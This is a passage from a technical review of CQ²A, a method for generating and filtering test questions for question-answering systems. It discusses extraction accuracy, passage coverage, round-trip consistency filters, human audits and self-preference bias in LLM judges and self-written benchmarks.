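Neither extractor captures the order of events in the Marrow Bridge passage. Lindqvist designed the bridge after the flood, and the word "after" connects two whole events. The entity extractor drops the clause that begins with "after". The relation extractor's triples hold only two noun phrases with a verb between them, so they have no place for "after" or the two events. A question about the designer might mention the flood in passing, but CQ²A would not specifically test whether the design came before or after it.

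After extracting the triples, De Santis and colleagues ask the model whether one event came before, after or during another. They ask about each pair in both orders and accept the result only if the two replies agree. If the model puts the flood before the design, it must also put the design after the flood. A tester could add the same step to CQ²A and use "after" as an expected answer.

### How often extractors make mistakes

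Before language models could do this work, question generators got their relations from open information extraction. *DiffIE* (Fedorov and Malykh, 2026) describes this as extracting triples from text without a fixed list of relations. Such a tool can extract "designed" or "destroyed" even if nobody specified those relations beforehand.

Li and colleagues used such a tool to keep questions on topic. One of their sentences gives the "daily mean temperature in January, the area's coldest month", as 32.6 °F (0.3 °C). With 0.3 °C as the answer, an ordinary question generator wrote "What is the coldest temperature in Celsius?", apparently because "coldest" was closer to the answer than "mean". The extracted relation leaves out the aside about the coldest month. When a sentence yielded several relations, Li and colleagues chose the one that shared the most words with the answer, and broke ties by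 choosing the one with the highest confidence score.

They acknowledged that the extracted relations could be inaccurate, so they trained their model to use the full sentence too. An inaccurate relation could produce a bad question, but the answer still came from a person. In CQ²A, the relation is itself the expected answer, so its accuracy matters more.

Researchers usually score these tools by comparing their triples with a list that people have prepared. Precision *P* is the share of the tool's triples that match the list, and recall *R* is the share of the list that the tool finds. The F1 score combines them:

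F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Fedorov and Malykh collected F1 scores, out of 100, for several systems on two benchmarks. CaRB gives partial credit for overlapping words. BenchIE lists the acceptable wordings of each fact and gives credit only for a match.

| System | CaRB | BenchIE |
|---|---|---|
| ClausIE (2013), based on grammar rules | 45.0 | 34.0 |
| OpenIE6 (2020), a neural network | 52.7 | 25.0 |
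| DualOIE (2024), a neural network | 56.3 | not reported |
| ChatGPT with a prompt (2024) | 53.4 | not reported |
| DiffIE (2026), a neural network | 52.2 | 34.3 |

A tool loses points not only for false triples but also for facts it misses and for wordings that are not on the list, so a score of 34 does not mean that two thirds of its triples are false. A missing triple only gives the tester one fewer thing to ask about, while a false one can produce a wrong expected answer. The tester therefore most needs to know how many of the extracted triples the text supports.

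Manual checks suggest that language models extract triples with high precision. *Beyond Chunks and Graphs* (2025) describes a check of triples from 50 documents, about 12 per document. Precision was 95.9%, and only one document had a triple that its text did not support at all. But 33 documents had some kind of error, most often missing facts (26 documents) or separate facts merged into one triple (20 documents).

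The reported recall of 98.2% looks too high. If 26 documents each lacked at least one fact, out of roughly 600 facts altogether, recall could not have been above about 96%.

*A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) reports a similar result for 6,014 triples that a language model extracted for a research assistant, of which 2.4% were faulty. Most of the faulty triples were related to the source text but not directly stated in it. Of all the triples, 0.65% had no basis in the text and 0.27% distorted its meaning. In one distorted triple, media misrepresentation worsened legal barriers instead of resulting from them. At a rate of 2.4%, 10,000 triples would include about 240 unreliable expected answers for the later filters to catch.

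Language models do not always outperform other extraction tools on the same text. *KGCQual* (Misra, Udandarao et al., 2026) scored open information extraction tools and three language models on how well their triples preserved the nouns and verbs of each sentence, with 0 as a perfect score. The extraction tool ClausIE came first on two of the three datasets, scoring 0.22 and 0.24, while the best language model on each scored 0.28. On the third, the best language model scored 0.24 and ClausIE 0.25.

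But this measure is poorly suited to testing because it scores nouns and verbs separately, so [the ferry landing, destroyed, a flood] would score as well as the correct triple. On the third dataset, the best language model scored slightly better than the triples people had written.

Misra and colleagues also cite evidence that open information extraction tools mishandle negation in up to 40% of cases. If the passage stated that the city did not close the bridge to cars, such a tool might drop the "not" and extract the opposite claim.

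Small language models can also be more selective than the older tools. In *LLM-based Zero-shot Triple Extraction for Automated Ontology Generation from Software Engineering Standards* (2025), a model with 7 billion parameters extracted 42 triples from software engineering standards, while Stanford's open information extraction tool extracted 74. The model's triples were generally more precise. In the same comparison, whole triples were harder to get right than single entities, because a mistake in any of the three parts makes the triple wrong. If each part were right 95% of the time and the errors were independent, only 86% of triples would be entirely right.

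A language model seems a sound choice for extracting relations, mainly because it can process the whole passage. A tool that works on one sentence at a time can extract [Ada Lindqvist, designed, it] but cannot link "it" to the Marrow Bridge. It is uncertain how well GPT-4o mini did this job in CQ²A, because Liu and colleagues checked the finished questions but did not report separate error rates for the entities and triples.

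### Passage coverage

The main promise of starting from the passage is that the tests can reach facts that no existing question mentions. To measure this, Liu and colleagues calculated passage coverage, the share of the text that the generated questions ask about:

coverage = total length of the matched segments / length of the passage

GPT-4o received the full passage and all the questions about it, with instructions to match each question to the part of the passage it concerned. It had the same task for QAQA and QAAskeR+, the two methods compared with CQ²A, both of which alter existing questions.

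| Dataset | CQ²A | QAQA | QAAskeR+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 79% | 43% | 39% |
| SQuAD2 | 85% | 29% | 53% |
| NarrativeQA | 51% | 6% | 49% |

By these figures, CQ²A leads QAQA by an average of 45.7 percentage points across the three datasets, and QAAskeR+ by 24.7. The paper's text gives the lead over QAQA as 43.7 points, which is probably a slip, since its other average matches the table.

CQ²A's lead in coverage varies widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. It covered far more of the BoolQ and SQuAD2 passages than either competitor, but on NarrativeQA it was only two points ahead of QAAskeR+. So a method that begins with existing questions can sometimes cover nearly as much text. Coverage also tends to rise with the number of questions, so some of CQ²A's lead may come from writing several questions for every answer it extracts.

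The figures also depend on how much text GPT-4o matches to each question. The Marrow Bridge passage has 28 words. If GPT-4o matched "Who designed the Marrow Bridge?" to the four words "Ada Lindqvist designed it", coverage would be 14%. If it matched the question to the whole sentence, coverage would be 46%, even though the question has nothing to do with the ferry landing or 1928. This matters less when comparing methods, if GPT-4o treats their questions alike, but it makes a figure such as 85% hard to interpret by itself.

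Low coverage is more informative than high coverage. If half of a passage has no questions about it, the system's reading of that half is untested. High coverage does not show that the system's reading has been fully tested, just as a test can run a line of code without checking that its result is right. Questions about when the bridge opened, who designed it, and which vehicles the city banned from it could cover the whole Marrow Bridge passage if GPT-4o matched each question to a full sentence. A system could answer all three correctly and still wrongly place the flood after the design.

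## Writing a question for a chosen answer

Once a tester has chosen "Ada Lindqvist" as an expected answer, the tester needs a question that it answers. Researchers call writing one for a chosen answer answer-aware question generation. *A literature review of research on question generation in education* contrasts this with answer-unaware generation, in which a program receives only the text and selects what to ask about.

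Modern generators write the question *Q* one word at a time. If *q*ₜ is the word at position *t*, the probability of the whole question is a product:

*P*(*Q* | passage, answer) = ∏ₜ *P*(*q*ₜ | passage, answer, *q*₁, …, *q*ₜ₋₁)

The answer is part of what the generator reads, so its words can easily end up in the question.

### From rules to prompts

The earliest generators used hand-written rules or templates to turn a statement into a question. Li and colleagues cite examples from 2003 and 2010. A simple rule might replace "Ada Lindqvist" with "who" and produce "Who designed it after a flood destroyed the ferry landing in 1928?" This question asks for the right person but keeps the pronoun "it", which is unclear without the passage.

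In 2017 researchers began training neural networks on the human questions in SQuAD. The networks' wording was less rigid, but the first networks did not receive an answer as input, so nobody could control what the questions were about. Later networks received the answer's position in the sentence and could copy words from the passage. This led to answer leaks, in which the question contains part of its own answer. From the sentence "John Francis O'Hara was elected president of Notre Dame in 1934", one network generated "Who was elected John Francis?"

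*Improving Neural Question Generation using Answer Separation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2018) reduced leaks of the answer into the question by replacing the answer in the passage with a placeholder and supplying it separately. With the placeholder, 9.5% of questions included part of the answer and 0.6% included all of it, compared with 24.0% and 2.9% for an earlier generator. Trained generators also relied too much on the words nearest the answer. Li and colleagues found that one of them scored up to 36% lower when the words it needed were, on average, more than ten words from the answer.

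A large language model can write questions from an instruction, without special training for the task. *Investigating Answerability of LLMs for Long-Form Question Answering* (2023) reports, however, that Alpaca, an early open model trained to follow instructions, wrote questions that were unanswerable or contained gibberish more than 80% of the time. Newer models write fluently, but their questions can still have a different answer from the chosen one.

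### CQ²A's two prompts

When the expected answer is an entity, CQ²A gives GPT-4o mini the entity, the sentence containing it, and the passage. It prompts the model for at least five questions whose answer is exactly that word or phrase, each with an explanation of why the answer fits. The questions should sound natural and have only one possible answer, and they may include details from elsewhere in the passage to make them harder. They must be longer than 25 characters, which rules out "Who designed the bridge?" (24 characters) but allows "Who designed the Marrow Bridge?"

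Liu and colleagues ask for explanations because language models often do better when they write out their reasoning. But their format puts each explanation after its question, so the explanation can improve only later questions in the list. The explanations also give CQ²A's filters something to check.

When the expected answer is the relation in a triple, the prompt calls for at least ten questions. Each question must include both entities but not the relation, which must be the only possible answer. For [a flood, destroyed, the ferry landing], a suitable question is "What did a flood do to the ferry landing in 1928?" The prompt includes worked examples with reasoning.

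Relations are harder to ask about than entities. The model can ask about Ada Lindqvist by replacing her name with "who" and keeping "designed", which makes clear what the question is about. Asking about "designed" means removing the verb, and English has no question word that stands for a verb. "What did Ada Lindqvist do to the Marrow Bridge?" sounds as if she damaged it. "What was Ada Lindqvist's connection with the Marrow Bridge?" is more natural, but invites the answer "she was its designer", which uses a noun instead of the verb.

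Liu and colleagues report that language models had trouble using the triple and the passage together to write a question about the relation. They request ten questions instead of five because they expect to discard more. Before filtering, about a third of the relation questions in their samples were correct, compared with about four fifths of the entity questions.

Here are four questions that a model might write about the Marrow Bridge passage:

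| Question | Expected answer | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Who designed the Marrow Bridge? | Ada Lindqvist | Good entity question |
| What did a flood do to the ferry landing in 1928? | destroyed | Good relation question |
| What did the flood that destroyed the ferry landing do to it? | destroyed | Answer leak |
| Which year was important in the history of the Marrow Bridge? | 1964 | Ambiguous, because 1931 also fits |

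A system can answer the question that leaks its answer by copying a word from it, so the test may miss a failure. The ambiguous question can cause a false alarm, because a system could reasonably answer "1931", which doesn't match the expected answer.

### Naming the type of answer

*FLEEK* (Fatahi Bayat, Qian and colleagues, 2023) presents a fact-checking tool that extracts facts from a text, writes a question about each one, and looks for the answers in a knowledge graph and on the web. To make the questions more specific, a language model first identifies the type of the expected answer and then writes a question that names that type. For example, to check that Taylor Swift was born in 1989, the tool asks "In which year was Taylor Swift born?", because the answer to "When was Taylor Swift born?" would probably be a full date.

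Naming the answer type would also improve "When did the city close the Marrow Bridge to lorries?", which a system could answer with "after the bridge had been open for 33 years". If the question begins "In which year" instead, the only correct answer is 1964. But naming the type cannot fix the ambiguous question in the table. That question already asks for a year, and 1931 and 1964 both fit.

FLEEK deals with this second kind of ambiguity by adding context. It can split one event into linked triples, such as one recording that Taylor Swift moved to Nashville and another that she was 14 at the time. When it writes a question about the city, it also gives the model the triple about her age, so the question asks which city she moved to at 14. For the Marrow Bridge, a linked triple could record that the closure applied to lorries. The question would then be "In which year did the city close the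 Marrow Bridge to lorries?", and 1931 would not be a correct answer.

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues evaluated FLEEK as a complete fact-checker, on 50 language-model responses and 50 Wikipedia sentences, so the results do not show how much either step improved the questions. Both steps are easy to add, however, since each needs only two examples in the prompt.

### Reverse question answering

Balepur, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Question Answering*, tested how well 16 language models could write a question for a given answer without a passage. They used 3,443 question-and-answer pairs of four types:

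| Type of answer | Example question | Answer | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole number from 100 to 999 | What is 26 times 4? | 104 | 900 |
| Number with text | When did Pope Hormisdas die? | 523 AD | 743 |
| Well-known fact | Who is the artist that painted Starry Night? | Vincent van Gogh | 900 |
| Obscure fact | What is the final painting by Paolo Uccello? | The Hunt in the Forest | 900 |

Each model answered the questions. Separately, it received only the answers and had to write a one-sentence question for each. The question could not contain the answer or have any other correct answer. GPT-4o judged whether each question met its target and agreed with human verdicts 90% of the time.

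For both types of numerical answer, the models were much better at answering questions than at writing them. On whole numbers, the gap in accuracy exceeded 80 percentage points for some models. For the two types of fact, they were slightly better at writing than at answering in 31 of 32 comparisons. Balepur and colleagues therefore suggest that people using a model to build question-answer pairs should write the questions themselves when the answers are numbers, and write the answers themselves when the answers are text.

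The models then tried to answer their own questions. Asked for a question with the answer 488, GPT-4 wrote "What is the sum of the first eight prime numbers?" and then correctly answered 77. Given the answer "127 countries", Claude Opus asked how many members of the United Nations have no veto in the Security Council, and then correctly answered 188. In such cases the model could work out the right answer to its question, but had not used that ability to catch the error while writing. When the chosen answer was a whole number, the bad questions often involved several steps of arithmetic, while the good ones usually needed only one step or a simple fact.

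These results probably exaggerate the difficulty of writing questions from a passage. A model that can see the Marrow Bridge passage only has to read what happened in 1964 to ask about that year, whereas the models in this study had to recall a fact or invent a calculation. But the study supports CQ²A's consistency check, which removes a question if the language model's own answer differs from the chosen one. The check would have caught both the 488 and the 127 questions. It can also discard good questions, since models sometimes wrote a valid question about an obscure fact and then answered it wrongly.

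### How the questions differ from human ones

When language models choose what to ask, they ask for descriptions much more often than people do. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Ask Good Questions?*, had four models each write 1,024 questions about the same 256 Wikipedia passages. They compared these with two datasets of human questions: TriviaQA, which quiz enthusiasts compiled, and HotpotQA, which paid workers wrote from several paragraphs at a time. The ranges below run from the lowest to the highest dataset or model:

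| | Human datasets | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about who someone is or who did something | 34.2–39.7% | 9.3–14.8% |
| Questions about a specific fact or figure | 9.5–10.5% | 18.3–30.5% |
| Questions that need a description | 1.5–3.0% | 27.1–44.7% |
| Average question length | 14.0–18.0 words | 15.3–23.6 words |
| Average answer length | 2.0–2.2 words | 7.3–13.7 words |

The models' answer lengths were measured after the researchers had shortened the answers as much as they could without lowering their quality ratings. Part of the difference comes from the design of the two human datasets, which both consist of questions with short answers. Testers can largely avoid the problem of long answers by choosing the answer first. If the expected answer is "Ada Lindqvist", the model is unlikely to write a question that calls for a description of how she designed the bridge.

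The answering model generally gave satisfactory answers to the models' questions when it had the passage. Without the passage, it failed to answer about a quarter of them properly, which implies that a model could answer most of them from memory. This is another reason to choose seed passages on obscure subjects.

The wording of a question can also make it easier for a system that only matches words. *LLMs in the Classroom* (2025) compared an instructor's quiz questions with ChatGPT's and found that ChatGPT's were closer to the textbook's wording, with an average similarity of 0.21 versus 0.14. But students scored lower on ChatGPT's questions (74% versus 83%), so the closer wording did not make them easier for people.

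Students in that study were no better at recognising one kind of question than the other. *A ChatGPT-based approach for questions generation in higher education* (2025), by contrast, reports that lecturers correctly identified the author of up to 13.5 out of 15 questions, and that some of ChatGPT's were vague. Selection may explain part of the difference, because the instructor in the classroom study used only the ChatGPT questions that had passed two rounds of checks. In *Enhancing Student Learning with LLM-Generated Retrieval Practice Questions* (2025), teachers checked multiple-choice questions that a model wrote from their course materials and rejected about two thirds of them. Some of the rejected questions had ambiguous answers or asked about a concept that the model had made up, but others were merely too easy, which matters less when the purpose is to find a system's mistakes.

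*Bringing legal knowledge to the public by constructing a legal question bank* (2025) found that human workers writing questions about legal web pages usually read one paragraph, asked about it, and moved on. Only 10.1% of their questions were too general for a single paragraph to answer, compared with 16.8% of a language model's. CQ²A's entity prompt probably makes a model's questions less broad, since it directs the model to a phrase in one sentence.

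### Scores for naturalness

Liu and colleagues argue that a test is more useful if a real user might ask the question. To measure this, they sampled 100 passages from each dataset and had GPT-4o rate the questions from 0 to 5 on three criteria: whether a person would phrase the question that way, whether it has one clear topic, and whether its subject and answer appear in the passage. These are the averages of the three ratings:

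| Dataset | CQ²A, entities | CQ²A, relations | QAQA | QAAskeR+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 4.45 | 4.59 | 2.60 | 2.91 |
| SQuAD2 | 4.42 | 4.66 | 2.24 | 4.23 |
| NarrativeQA | 4.08 | 4.38 | 2.65 | 3.68 |

QAQA's printed average for SQuAD2 is wrong, because its three ratings (2.43, 1.89 and 2.99) average 2.44. The paper's text also gives 3.27 as QAQA's average for BoolQ, but 3.27 is its rating for the third criterion alone.

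QAQA did worst on having one clear topic (ratings of about 1.9) because of the sentences it inserts. The low ratings confirm that few users would write such a question, but the test can still reveal a weakness in the system.

GPT-4o gave all these scores, and GPT-4o mini wrote CQ²A's questions. Several studies have found that language models favour text from other models by the same developer. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato et al., 2025) compared nine models' ratings with human ratings of the same responses. GPT and Claude models scored other models from their own developer higher than the human ratings justified, while Llama and Mistral models did not.

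Measuring favouritism is tricky because a judge may prefer its own family's text simply because that text is better. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, got around this by comparing different judges of the same text. If *P*(*j*, *f*) is the average support that judge family *j* gives to responses from family *f*, then:

favouritism of *f* = *P*(*f*, *f*) − average of *P*(*j*, *f*) over all other families *j*

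The Qwen judge gave Qwen responses an average support of 0.620, while judges from other families gave them 0.544, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. Across the four families, the difference ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points. No judge rated its own responses, only those of another model in its family. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini are related in the same way. Familiarity may be part of the cause, since text from their own family was more predictable to the judges, and accounting for this reduced the measured effect by 61%.

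Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o detailed scoring rules, but these may not have done much to stop it favouring its own output. In the medical evaluations in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than other judges did with fixed criteria, and 1.26 places higher without them. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found favouritism even on criteria that a program can check, such as whether a response contains commas. A majority vote among judges from five model families reduced this favouritism but did not eliminate it.

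Favouritism is unlikely to explain CQ²A's lead of 1.4 to 2.2 points out of 5 over QAQA. The largest distortion that Pombal and colleagues measured on a medical benchmark was 10 points out of 100, or half a point on this scale. But CQ²A leads QAAskeR+ on SQuAD2 by only 0.19 points for entity questions and 0.43 for relation questions, so favouritism could explain all of that lead. Zhang and colleagues saw no clear sign that GPT-4o favoured its own questions, but GPT-4o was rating the answers to the questions, not their wording. A better comparison would use human raters or judges from several other model families.

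An earlier measure, *AEON* (2022), does not ask a model for its opinion. It hides each word of a text in turn and has the language model BERT estimate the probability of that word from the others. The naturalness score combines the lowest and the average of these probabilities:

naturalness = 0.6 × lowest probability + 0.4 × average probability

The lowest probability gets the greater weight because one bad word can spoil an otherwise fine sentence. AEON is designed for tests made by replacing words in existing texts, such as film reviews. People judged 57% of a sample of such tests unnatural, and 44% were false alarms. Keeping only the tests that AEON scored well for both naturalness and similarity to the original text reduced the share of false alarms to 26%.

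The naturalness score is a weak filter for unnatural text. Given one natural and one unnatural test, it would rank them correctly about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It also penalises unusual names, since BERT could hardly predict "Marrow" in "Who designed the Marrow Bridge?" The score is computed without the passage, so "Who designed the ferry landing?" would probably score higher, although the passage does not answer it.

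## Removing faulty tests before use

A question that the passage doesn't answer is a bad test, even if it sounds natural. Language models write enough bad questions that CQ²A runs every question through a filter before testing.

### Kinds of fault

Liu and colleagues divide faulty questions into two groups. Some are unfaithful to the passage because they add a fact it doesn't contain or distort one it does. In an example from *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021), a language model was given a passage about the television series *Doctor Who* and had to write a question with the answer "Derek Jacobi", one of several actors who played a character called the Master. It wrote "Who replaced John Simm as the Tenth Doctor?", although in the passage Simm also played the Master.

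Other questions break an instruction in the prompt. They may leak the answer, stop halfway, or have no clear focus. Liu and colleagues seem to include questions with several right answers in this group. Testers should check for those separately, because such a question can be complete, clearly worded and faithful to the passage.

| Fault | Question | Expected answer | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful to the passage | Who designed the bridge that replaced the ferry landing? | Ada Lindqvist | The passage does not state that the bridge replaced the landing |
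| Answer leak | Which Lindqvist designed the Marrow Bridge? | Ada Lindqvist | The question contains half of the answer |
| Incomplete question | What did a flood do to the? | destroyed | The object is missing |
| Several right answers | What happened to the Marrow Bridge? | opened in 1931 | The city also closed it to lorries |

### Rule checks

CQ²A begins with three rules:

- The expected answer cannot be a pronoun, a word such as "this", or a verb such as "is".
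- The explanation that GPT-4o mini wrote for the question must contain the expected entity or, for a relation question, the triple.
- The question cannot contain the expected answer.

The rule about pronouns and verbs largely repeats the checks that CQ²A ran when it extracted the answers. The rule about explanations can reveal when a model has strayed from its subject, since an explanation of why the answer is Ada Lindqvist should mention her. The last rule removes questions that obviously leak their answers. If it looks only for an exact match, it will miss "Which Lindqvist designed the Marrow Bridge?" and "What destruction did a flood cause at the ferry landing?", where the expected answer is "destroyed". The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how a model's developers filtered their question sets using both string comparison and a language model's judgement, which could catch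 both leaks.

None of CQ²A's rules compares the question with the passage. "Who designed the bridge that replaced the ferry landing?" would pass all three.

### The consistency check

CQ²A next has GPT-4o mini answer every question five times. It gives the model the passage and the question but not the expected answer, and prompts it to reply with only the answer. CQ²A then takes the most common reply and compares it with the expected answer, using vectors from the SimCSE model. It keeps the question if their cosine similarity is at least 0.75.

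Suppose the question is "Who designed the ferry landing?" and the expected answer is "Ada Lindqvist". If GPT-4o mini replies "unknown" three times and "Ada Lindqvist" twice, CQ²A compares "unknown" with "Ada Lindqvist" and should discard the question.

Voting smooths out random variation, but it can also hide ambiguity. The model might answer "What happened to the Marrow Bridge?" with "opened in 1931" three times and "closed to lorries" twice. "Opened in 1931" wins the vote, so CQ²A keeps a question with two right answers. A tester could require all five replies to match the expected answer, but this would remove more good questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* checked for ambiguity directly by having a language model compare the expected answer with a common alternative. It dropped the question if the model preferred the alternative or judged that both answers or neither fitted.

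Five matching replies can also all be wrong, because repeating a question can only correct mistakes that vary from one attempt to the next. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed experiments in which models answered each question 50 times. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the questions, and that answer was wrong for 48% of those questions. CQ²A's error rate should be far lower, because reading a short passage is much easier than answering GPQA questions and CQ²A also requires the reply to match an answer chosen in advance.

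### Earlier round-trip filters

The consistency check comes from research on training data. In *Synthetic QA Corpora Generation with Roundtrip Consistency*, Alberti, Andor and colleagues (2019) used three models in turn. One picked an answer from a passage, another wrote a question for it, and a third answered the question. The researchers kept the question if the two answers matched. For example, from a passage about baseball in 1903, the models picked "1903", wrote "when did the red sox first go to the world series", and answered "1903".

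Alberti and colleagues generated two questions for each of 8 million stretches of text, one with models trained on SQuAD2 and the other with models trained on a dataset of Google queries. The filter kept 2.4 million questions from the SQuAD2 models and 3.2 million from the Google-query models. In a hand-checked sample, only 39% of 46 kept questions were correct, compared with 16% of 44 discarded ones. Filtering still improved the models trained on the questions. Training can tolerate many bad examples, but a test suite is of little use if most of its questions are faulty.

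Later researchers changed both the filter and what they fed into it. The filter also threw away valid questions, so Puri, Spring and colleagues, in *Training Question Answering Models From Synthetic Data* (2020), generated two questions for each answer and filtered them separately. An answer could then be kept even if one of its questions was rejected. CQ²A requests five or ten questions per answer.

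Early filters were usually separate models trained on human-labelled questions. The filter for search queries in *Promptagator* (2022) was trained only on the generated data it then filtered, and it still improved the results. In *Can LLMs Augment Low-Resource Reading Comprehension Datasets?* (2023), GPT-4 answered its own questions a second time and kept only those on which its two answers agreed. *Back-Training excels Self-Training at Unsupervised Domain Adaptation of Question Generation* (2021) calls a filter self-consistent if the same model generates and checks, and cross-consistent if different models do. CQ²A's check is self-consistent because GPT-4o mini does both.

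### The human audit

To measure the combined effect of the rules and the consistency check, Liu and colleagues sampled 100 entity questions and 100 relation questions from each dataset, both before and after filtering. Two researchers independently labelled all 1,200 questions, then discussed their disagreements until they agreed. Before this discussion, their agreement was 0.76 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Liu and colleagues do not say whether the labellers knew which questions had passed the filters.

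| Questions | Correct | Unfaithful to the passage | Instruction broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, entities | 82% → 97% | 14% → 2% | 4% → 1% |
| SQuAD2, entities | 78% → 97% | 21% → 3% | 1% → 0% |
| NarrativeQA, entities | 87% → 98% | 10% → 2% | 3% → 0% |
| BoolQ, relations | 40% → 95% | 13% → 3% | 47% → 2% |
| SQuAD2, relations | 27% → 98% | 18% → 2% | 55% → 0% |
| NarrativeQA, relations | 32% → 96% | 26% → 3% | 42% → 1% |

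Filtering raised the average share of correct entity questions from 82.3% to 97.3%, and the average share of correct relation questions from 33.0% to 96.3%. Before filtering, most of the faulty entity questions were unfaithful to the passage, while most of the faulty relation questions broke an instruction. After filtering, 15 of the 19 remaining faulty questions were unfaithful. A simple rule can detect many leaks, but detecting invented facts depends on the same model that may have generated them.

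The remaining faulty questions, about 3% of the suite, can still distort the results. If a system answers 90% of the good questions correctly but is marked wrong on every faulty one, the suite will produce about one false alarm for every three real failures.

### How well the filters separate good questions from bad

The audit doesn't directly show how likely a good or faulty question is to survive. Bayes' rule, written in terms of odds, gives the ratio between the two chances:

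P(good | kept) / P(faulty | kept) = [P(kept | good) / P(kept | faulty)] × [P(good) / P(faulty)]

Filtering raised the odds that a SQuAD2 relation question was good from 27:73 (0.37) to 98:2 (49). Since the odds rose about 130-fold, a good question was about 130 times as likely to survive filtering as a faulty one. For SQuAD2 entity questions, the odds rose from 78:22 to 97:3, a ratio of only about 9. The ratio was also higher for relation questions than for entity questions on BoolQ (29 against about 7) and NarrativeQA (51 against about 7).

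With samples of 100, these ratios are very uncertain. The figure of 130 is based on two faulty questions; it would be 87 if the labellers had found three, or 268 if they had found one. Its approximate 95% confidence interval is 30 to 575. For SQuAD2 entity questions, the interval is about 3 to 32. The filters clearly work better than chance on SQuAD2's relation questions, but the exact figure is unreliable.

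A ratio also does not show how many good questions the filters lose. A filter that kept every good question and one in 130 faulty ones would have the same ratio as one that kept a tenth of the good questions and one in 1,300 faulty ones. Liu and colleagues do not report the share of questions that CQ²A discarded, but the audit implies a minimum. Of the SQuAD2 relation questions, 27% were good before filtering and 98% of those kept were good, so the filters kept at most 27/98, or about 28%, and discarded at least 72%. For SQuAD2 entity questions, the minimum discarded is about 20%. These figures are also subject to sampling error.

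Alberti and colleagues reported how many questions they discarded, so it is easier to estimate how many correct questions their filter lost. A correct question was only about twice as likely to pass the filter as an incorrect one, and the filter discarded between 38% and 49% of the correct questions. These estimates are based on the 90 questions they inspected. Newer models should do better at both tasks.

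### Questions that the checker gets wrong

When GPT-4o mini's reply doesn't match the expected answer, either the question is faulty or GPT-4o mini has made a mistake. CQ²A discards the question in both cases. *End-to-End Synthetic Data Generation for Domain Adaptation of Question Answering Systems* (2020) raised this objection to round-trip filters, noting that a high-quality question can be difficult for the filtering model. It proposed instead ranking questions by the probability the generator assigned to them, without answering them.

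GPT-4o mini therefore passes almost every test in the finished suite, however badly it answers other questions about the same passages. UnifiedQA-v2 still fails many of the tests because it is much weaker.

For any other system, the effect depends on how often it and the checker are wrong about the same questions. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied cases in which two models accept the same false claim. They used a formula that applies to any two models whose answers are either right or wrong:

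shared errors = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two models' error rates, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. Suppose the checker gets 10% of good questions wrong and the system gets 20% wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 2% of the questions, so the filter would hide a tenth of the system's errors. With a correlation of 0.25, about the average that Gorbett and colleagues found for the models' yes/no outputs, both would be wrong on 5%, and the filter would hide a quarter. If the system also got 10% wrong, with the same correlation, the filter would hide about a third of its errors. So an equally strong system can still fail some tests, as long as it doesn't make exactly the same mistakes as the checker.

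Models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one collection of benchmarks, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although the two have no publicly known connection. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors. So as systems and checkers improve, the filter may hide a larger share of the remaining errors.

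Keeping only the questions that one model can answer is likely to make a test easier for other models too. In *CaTS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark about data that changes over time, all five of the other models tested did better on questions that Qwen 2.5 Omni answered correctly than on those it got wrong, by between 5 and 29 percentage points. InternVL 2.5, for example, scored 72% on the first group and 43% on the second. Some of the questions that Qwen missed may have been faulty, which would exaggerate the gap.

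A faulty question can also pass if the model makes the same mistake when writing and answering it. GPT-4o mini might infer that the Marrow Bridge replaced the ferry landing, and make "replaced" the expected answer to a question about how the two were connected. When it is given the passage again to answer the question, it may well make the same inference and answer "replaced". The question passes because the two answers match, even though the passage doesn't support them.

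### Tests that favour the model that wrote them

If a model writes a test and supplies the answers, it tends to score too well on that test. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, had seven language models, including GPT-4o mini, write benchmarks. They divided each model's score by the average score of a group of reference models, so that harder and easier benchmarks could be compared. They then subtracted the same ratio on a human-made benchmark:

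self-bias = relative score on the model's own benchmark − relative score on the human benchmark

The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. A model that matched the reference models' average on the human mathematics benchmark would therefore score about 10% above their average on a benchmark it generated itself. Wrong expected answers accounted for 67% of the bias in mathematics and 80% in language understanding, because a model that mislabelled a question often made the same mistake when answering it. The rest came from the choice of subjects and the style of the questions.

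CQ²A should have fewer wrong answers of this sort for entities, which it copies from the passage, than for relations, which GPT-4o mini extracts. But when the expected answer is wrong, the consistency check may make the bias worse, because it keeps the wrong answers that GPT-4o mini repeats and removes the rest.

A model may also avoid material it handles badly. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts for translation from languages such as Bemba and Aymara into English. A separate scoring program rated a model's translations higher for texts it had written along with a reference translation than for texts it had written without one. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models avoided sentences they couldn't translate well. When each model both wrote the texts and judged all three models' translations,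 it ranked itself first.

Xu and colleagues chose languages in which the models were relatively weak, and had trouble measuring the bias in languages where all three models scored near the top. Neither study tested questions about a supplied passage, so the size of the bias on such questions is unknown. The bias doesn't directly help UnifiedQA-v2, which didn't write any of CQ²A's questions. But someone choosing between a GPT model and a competitor should not rely on a suite that GPT-4o mini wrote and filtered.

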